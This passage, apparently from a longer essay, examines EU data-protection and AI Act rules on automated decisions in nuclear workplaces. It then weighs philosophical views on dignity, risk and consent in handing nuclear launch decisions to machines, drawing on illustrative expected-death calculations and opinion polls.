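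A worker whose badge is locked for an afternoon can lose pay and reputation, so the lockout is not equivalent to a reactor trip, even though both are quick and reversible. If a plant lets software suspend people's access in an emergency, it should review each suspension quickly, keep paying the people affected and tell them why they were suspended.

### What European law gives workers and neighbours

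The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Such decisions need safeguards and a basis in a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. An employer cannot easily avoid these rules by having a manager approve every score. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

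A law can make an exception to this protection by authorising automated decisions for security reasons, and governments can restrict data rights to protect national security. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025, and the United States has no general federal equivalent.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned software that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, unless the purpose is medical or related to safety. Fatigue does not count as an emotion under the Act, so this provision does not stop a plant from using a camera to detect that an operator is falling asleep. Software marketed as detecting anger or distress would have to qualify for the medical or safety exception. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets safety as the protection of life and health, not of property.

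A nuclear plant has a better claim to the exception than almost any other workplace, because an angry employee in the control room could endanger thousands of people. But the plant would still have to show that the software worked. Lawmakers raised serious doubts about the science in the Act's preamble, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. If facial expressions are poor evidence of workers' intentions, scanning them intrudes on workers without making anyone safer.

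The Act sets further rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, which should cover many safety uses in nuclear plants. They also include AI used to monitor workers' behaviour or decide on dismissals, and any emotion recognition that the ban still allows. Providers will have to manage risks, keep logs and design their systems so that people can supervise them and stay aware of automation bias. Employers will have to tell workers before using such a system on them. Software that only drafts licence applications is not listed as high-risk, and the Act does not apply to purely military systems.

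These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review, they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including those in electricity supply and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. For now, a nuclear plant must obey the ban on emotion recognition and the data protection rules, but not the high-risk duties. Systems already in use when the duties begin will be largely exempt unless someone significantly changes their design.

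The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. A worker who lost a job partly because of a risk score could use this right. It does not cover systems in critical infrastructure, so people living near a reactor could not use it to ask about the software that helps run the plant. They have to rely on the licensing process and on officials who can explain why they approved the plant.

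## How a loss of dignity is weighed against lives saved

Suppose engineers could show that a machine would start fewer nuclear wars by mistake than people would. Anyone who still opposed the machine to protect the victims' dignity, whether for Heyns's reasons or Leveringhaus's, would be asking other people to accept a greater risk of death. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be justified. Some hold that dignity is an absolute limit on what anyone may do to a person. Others think the limit can be overridden to save enough lives, or that dignity is just one reason among many.

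An invented case makes these answers easier to compare. With people in charge, a country has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a nuclear war by accident, and the war would kill 10 million people. If a machine took over the launch decision, the chance would fall to 1 in 2,000. Multiplying the chance by the number of victims gives the expected deaths:

- People decide: 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000 a year.
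- The machine decides: 10,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5,000 a year.

Expected deaths are an average of many years in which nobody dies and rare years in which 10 million people do. Over a century, the chance of at least one accidental war is about 9.5% with people in charge and 4.9% with the machine. Both arrangements are assumed to deter attacks equally well.

A government could do better still by requiring both a president's order and the machine's agreement, since a mistaken launch would then require both to be wrong at once. Accepting this arrangement avoids most of the conflict between dignity and safety, except for a government that thinks a machine's veto would weaken deterrence or that people are too slow to take part at all.

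### Dignity as an absolute limit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe believed that deliberately killing innocent people is always wrong. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree because he had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She granted that the bombs had probably saved many lives, given what the Allies were demanding, but she did not think this justified them. Among critics of autonomous weapons, Asaro comes closest to an absolute view, because he thinks no gain in accuracy could make a machine's output count as justice.

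After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let its air force shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers were about to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006. It held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects if it killed them to save people on the ground, even if the passengers had only minutes to live.

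Someone who thinks delegation violates dignity in this absolute way would refuse the machine and accept 5,000 more expected deaths a year. But the people who would die in those extra accidental wars have dignity too. A defender of the absolute view can answer that dignity limits what a state may do and is not a quantity it should maximise. On this view, the state must not violate one person's dignity even to stop someone else from violating the dignity of many.

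That answer works better for the airliner, because the hijackers would be killing the people on the ground. In the nuclear case, the state that refuses the machine also owns the missiles that start the accidental war, so it is still responsible for the deaths if it leaves a president in charge. The defender would have to say that a president who destroys a city because of a false alarm wrongs its people less than a machine that does the same.

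Abolitionists would say that both arrangements violate the victims' dignity. If they are right, an absolute limit forbids both, and the government should give up its nuclear weapons. If the government keeps them anyway, the absolute view doesn't help it choose between the arrangements. It could choose the one that would lead to fewer violations, but that requires counting violations, which the absolute view was supposed to rule out.

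### A limit that gives way

Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, thinks that it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save a few others, but that it is permissible if the alternative is a catastrophe. Walzer makes a similar exception for what he calls a supreme emergency. He thought Britain could justify bombing German cities while it faced a Nazi victory and had no other way to fight back, but not once that danger had passed.

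Shany and Shereshevsky's own argument takes this form. They say that it makes autonomous weapons harder to defend by pointing to lives saved, but that this defence might still succeed for a weapon that "dramatically" outperformed people. They cite Leveringhaus as applying the same idea to killer robots.

Whether halving the risk is dramatic enough depends on where the threshold lies, and nobody has a convincing way to set it. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected that any particular number is arbitrary. If saving 5,000 lives is enough to justify the machine, it is hard to explain why saving 4,999 is not. The objection is fair, but it doesn't defeat the idea of a threshold. A speed limit of 30 is also somewhat arbitrary, and we can still be sure that driving at 100 past a school is wrong.

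Deciding which lives to count is harder. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 lives and the machine saves an average of 5,000 a year. It fails the test over one year but meets it over twenty, so whether it is right to install could depend on whether the budget is annual or long-term. Counting over the machine's whole working life seems more sensible, but it favours whoever promises that the machine will last longest. Counting only the worst outcome doesn't help either, because a war that kills 10 million people would exceed almost any threshold, even though the machine reduces the chance of one by only 1 in 2,000 a year.

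Walzer's exception also applies only when there is no other way to avoid the disaster. So a government that could halve the risk by taking its missiles off alert could not use it to justify handing the decision to a machine.

### One reason among others

In 1930, the British philosopher W. D. Ross argued that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm. He held that none of them always outranks the others, so we have to judge which matters most in each case. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed counting rights violations among the bad consequences we should try to prevent. Kahn reasons similarly when he ranks the careless killing of civilians as a worse violation of dignity than contempt for enemy soldiers.

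On this view, we can ask how bad the indignity would have to be to outweigh the lives saved. Let *d* be the extra badness of dying by a machine's decision, as a fraction of the badness of death itself. The machine is then better overall if

5,000 × (1 + *d*) < 10,000, which means that *d* < 1.

If the machine halved the deaths, each victim's indignity would have to be as bad as death to cancel out the benefit, and few people would say that it is. But if the machine reduced expected deaths only from 10,000 to 9,900, an indignity slightly more than 1% as bad as death would be enough reason to reject it. Someone who weighs dignity against lives can therefore oppose a machine that is only slightly safer.

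Many people seem to care whether a human controls the weapon used against them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute in which 60% of respondents would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than by an autonomous one. But this preference does not show how much extra risk of death they would accept to avoid the autonomous weapon.

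The formula also assumes that only the dead suffer an indignity. Heyns thought that when a machine kills in people's name, they lose something too, and billions of people would live under the threat of such a system. If each of them suffered a tiny indignity every year, the total might exceed the value of 5,000 lives.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected the idea that small harms to many people can add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. He imagined a technician trapped at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a football match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thought we should free him however many people are watching. If he is right, billions of slight indignities cannot outweigh thousands of deaths either.

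### When nobody knows the odds

So far the example has assumed that everyone knows the true risks. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed something and the machine's real accident rate is 1 in 100 a year. Its expected deaths become

(0.9 × 5,000) + (0.1 × 100,000) = 14,500 a year.

The machine now looks worse than the people it would replace, although it is still 90% likely to be twice as safe.

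| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Yearly chance of an accidental war | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| People decide | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Machine decides, and the tests are right | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Machine decides, with a 10% chance that the tests are badly wrong | 1 in 2,000, or possibly 1 in 100 | 14,500 |
| People decide, with the same doubt about them | 1 in 1,000, or possibly 1 in 100 | 19,000 |

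The machine breaks even with people when the chance that it is the dangerous kind is 1 in 19, or about 5%. Running it for a few years would not show which kind it is. Under Bayes' rule, ten years without an accidental war would lower a 10% chance that it is dangerous only to about 9%. Reaching the break-even point would take about 73 years without such a war, and a dangerous machine would more likely than not start one in that time.

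Supporters of the machine can reply that nobody has measured the human rate either. If there is also a 10% chance that the human rate is 1 in 100, expected deaths with people in charge rise to 19,000, and the machine is again the better choice. Doubt therefore counts against the machine only if we are less sure about its rate than about the human rate. It may be reasonable to be less sure about a new system, since people have run nuclear forces for decades without an accidental nuclear war, but this record is too short to rule out a high human rate.

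Real estimates vary widely. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median forecast was about 5% among experts and about 1% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. That is roughly 1 in 400 and 1 in 2,000 a year. These forecasts include deliberate wars, so they don't measure the risk of accidents alone, but the gap between them is larger than the gap between people and the machine in the example.

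People also find it hard to respond to such large numbers. In experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that support for nuclear strikes rose partly because of psychic numbing, the tendency for concern about victims to stop growing even as their number increases. A leader affected by it might know that 10 million deaths are ten times as bad as one million without feeling much difference.

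The weighing view remains coherent when the odds are unknown, but a government can't use it to decide what to do until somebody estimates them. If the machine's manufacturer or an official who wants to buy the machine provides that estimate, they may in effect have made the decision.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The foreword to Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, describes how in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and then decide whether to go ahead. Other physicists could check the calculations, whereas no one can check the odds that a president will misread a warning. But almost none of the people who would have died knew that anyone was taking the risk.

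A little over half the world's people live in countries without nuclear weapons, but smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from any target. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Some scientists think the smoke would do much less damage, but even a far smaller famine would kill many people whose governments had no part in the war.

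We can't require everyone's actual consent to every risk, because then nobody could drive a car. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits them. Drivers and pedestrians all face danger from traffic, and nearly all of them benefit from roads. A farmer in Zambia faces danger from American and Russian missiles, but neither country promises to use them to defend her.

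The arrangement is hardly fair to her, because the nuclear-armed states decide how much risk she faces and can ignore her objections. This is true even if, as supporters of deterrence can argue, she benefits because the weapons prevent a world war. The parties to the prohibition treaty have formally rejected the risk but still face it.

Her complaint applies to a human decision-maker too, since nobody asked her whether the president should make the decision. If she can't get rid of the missiles, she might well prefer a machine that halves her risk. But she would have good reason to ask for evidence that the machine is safer, and a government would probably keep most of that evidence secret.

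People who are not yet born can't be asked. They too would benefit from a lower risk, so they have no general reason to prefer human control, but they do have a reason to object to automatic retaliation. If officials set the conditions for a launch in 2027 and the system fired in 2060, it would kill people on behalf of citizens who had been too young to vote for those officials or had not been born. A later government could change the program, but only if it understood what its predecessors had built and why.

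### Elaine Scarry and the nuclear monarch

Citizens of nuclear-armed states have little say either, according to Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature. Her argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) runs roughly like this:

1. People form governments partly to protect themselves from violence, so a government needs their consent to go to war.
2. The American Constitution provides two brakes on war. Congress must debate and declare it, and the population must be willing to fight it. Scarry thinks the right to bear arms in the Second Amendment was meant to spread military power across the population for this reason.
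3. Nuclear weapons remove both brakes, because a president can kill millions of people without a vote in Congress or the agreement of a large army.
4. A country with such weapons has therefore given its leader the power of a monarch, and it must give up the weapons to restore democratic control.

Scarry objects to one person holding the power to launch, as a monarch would, so keeping a human in charge does not meet her objection. If a machine replaced the president, the number of people making the launch decision would fall from one to none, and the other 340 million Americans would still have no part in it. Replacing the launch crews would matter more to her argument, since it would remove the few remaining people whose refusal could slow or stop a launch.

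Even a leader who controls the launch decision may control it only in name if, as Lin imagines in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the leader has only an AI's recommendation to rely on. Citizens who had trusted their president's judgement would then be depending on the AI's.

A defender of automation could use Scarry's argument to support it. Congress has no time to debate during a missile attack, but it could debate a machine's launch rules in peacetime. This would be an improvement in one respect, because citizens would have more influence over those rules than they do over a president's private decision. But Congress would be approving wars against unknown enemies for unknown reasons, and it would probably have to do so in secret.

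Critics can also object that voters choose the president knowing what powers the office carries, and that an emergency leaves no time to consult them. Scarry answered the second objection in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), arguing that people can prepare for emergencies together, as they do when they learn to resuscitate strangers, and need not leave all the thinking to one leader. Her answer is more convincing for a country that can wait before retaliating than for one that might lose its only missiles within minutes.

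Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Edward Markey, have tried to restore one of the checks on launching nuclear weapons. In 2016 they first introduced a bill to stop a president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war. Lieu called launching a nuclear weapon "an obvious act of war", according to the Center for Public Integrity. The bill would give citizens a voice through Congress before a first strike, though foreigners would still have none. It would leave retaliation to the president, including retaliation triggered by a false alarm.

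### What the public accepts

Polls offer some evidence of what people would consent to, though they can't settle whether delegation is wrong. The clearest figures on nuclear AI come from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which surveyed 111 national security experts between late April and mid-July 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. 96% agreed that humans rather than AI should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% agreed that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The questions did not specify that the AI made fewer errors, so respondents who would accept an AI proven to do so could have given the same answers as those who would never accept one.

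Polls of the public are more often about AI weapons in general, and the wording matters. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,200 American adults in March for an advocacy group. Three-quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems". When asked whether AI weapons could ever be left to kill someone in war "without a human making the final decision", only 57% were opposed and 29% were in favour. The first statement invites agreement, which may explain part of the gap.

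Opposition to fully autonomous killing extends beyond the United States. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and Taiwan. They asked how appropriate it was for the military to use AI in six ways, from analysing satellite images to running a system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The autonomous system got the least support in every country. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were especially likely to oppose it, but they were not broadly opposed to military AI. Shany and Shereshevsky draw a similar line between autonomous weapons and software that advises.

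Support for autonomous weapons can rise when they offer a benefit. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2015 American experiment in which support was 41% when the weapons were presented as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when they were presented as more effective and protecting American soldiers. Rivalry has a similar effect. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them.

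In a 2025 University of Maryland survey of 1,202 American adults, a bipartisan majority favoured an international treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. Some supporters may have been thinking of dignity and others of the risk of mistakes, but their support alone does not show their reasons.

People also seem to weigh the benefits and harms of nuclear weapons more than they treat them as absolutely off limits. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) reports a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries that found broad support for both nuclear deterrence and disarmament. It also cites an American experiment in which nearly 60% would back nuclear strikes that killed two million Iranians to save 20,000 American soldiers. A public that weighs lives this way may value foreigners' lives far less than its own soldiers', which is a reason not to let one country's opinion polls decide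 what people elsewhere are owed.

People can support human control of nuclear weapons without trusting the person who has it. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll of 1,133 American adults, *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas*, 92% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans had little or no trust in Donald Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons. An earlier poll, described in El Baz's *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority*, found that 61% of Americans were uneasy that only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

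People with military training share this unease. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports that only 32% of 750 American veterans and serving personnel surveyed wanted the president to keep the power to launch alone. Asked to imagine being ordered to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, 44% said they would obey and 42% said they would refuse. Some of the others said they would ask for more information first, and one expected to "become violently ill".
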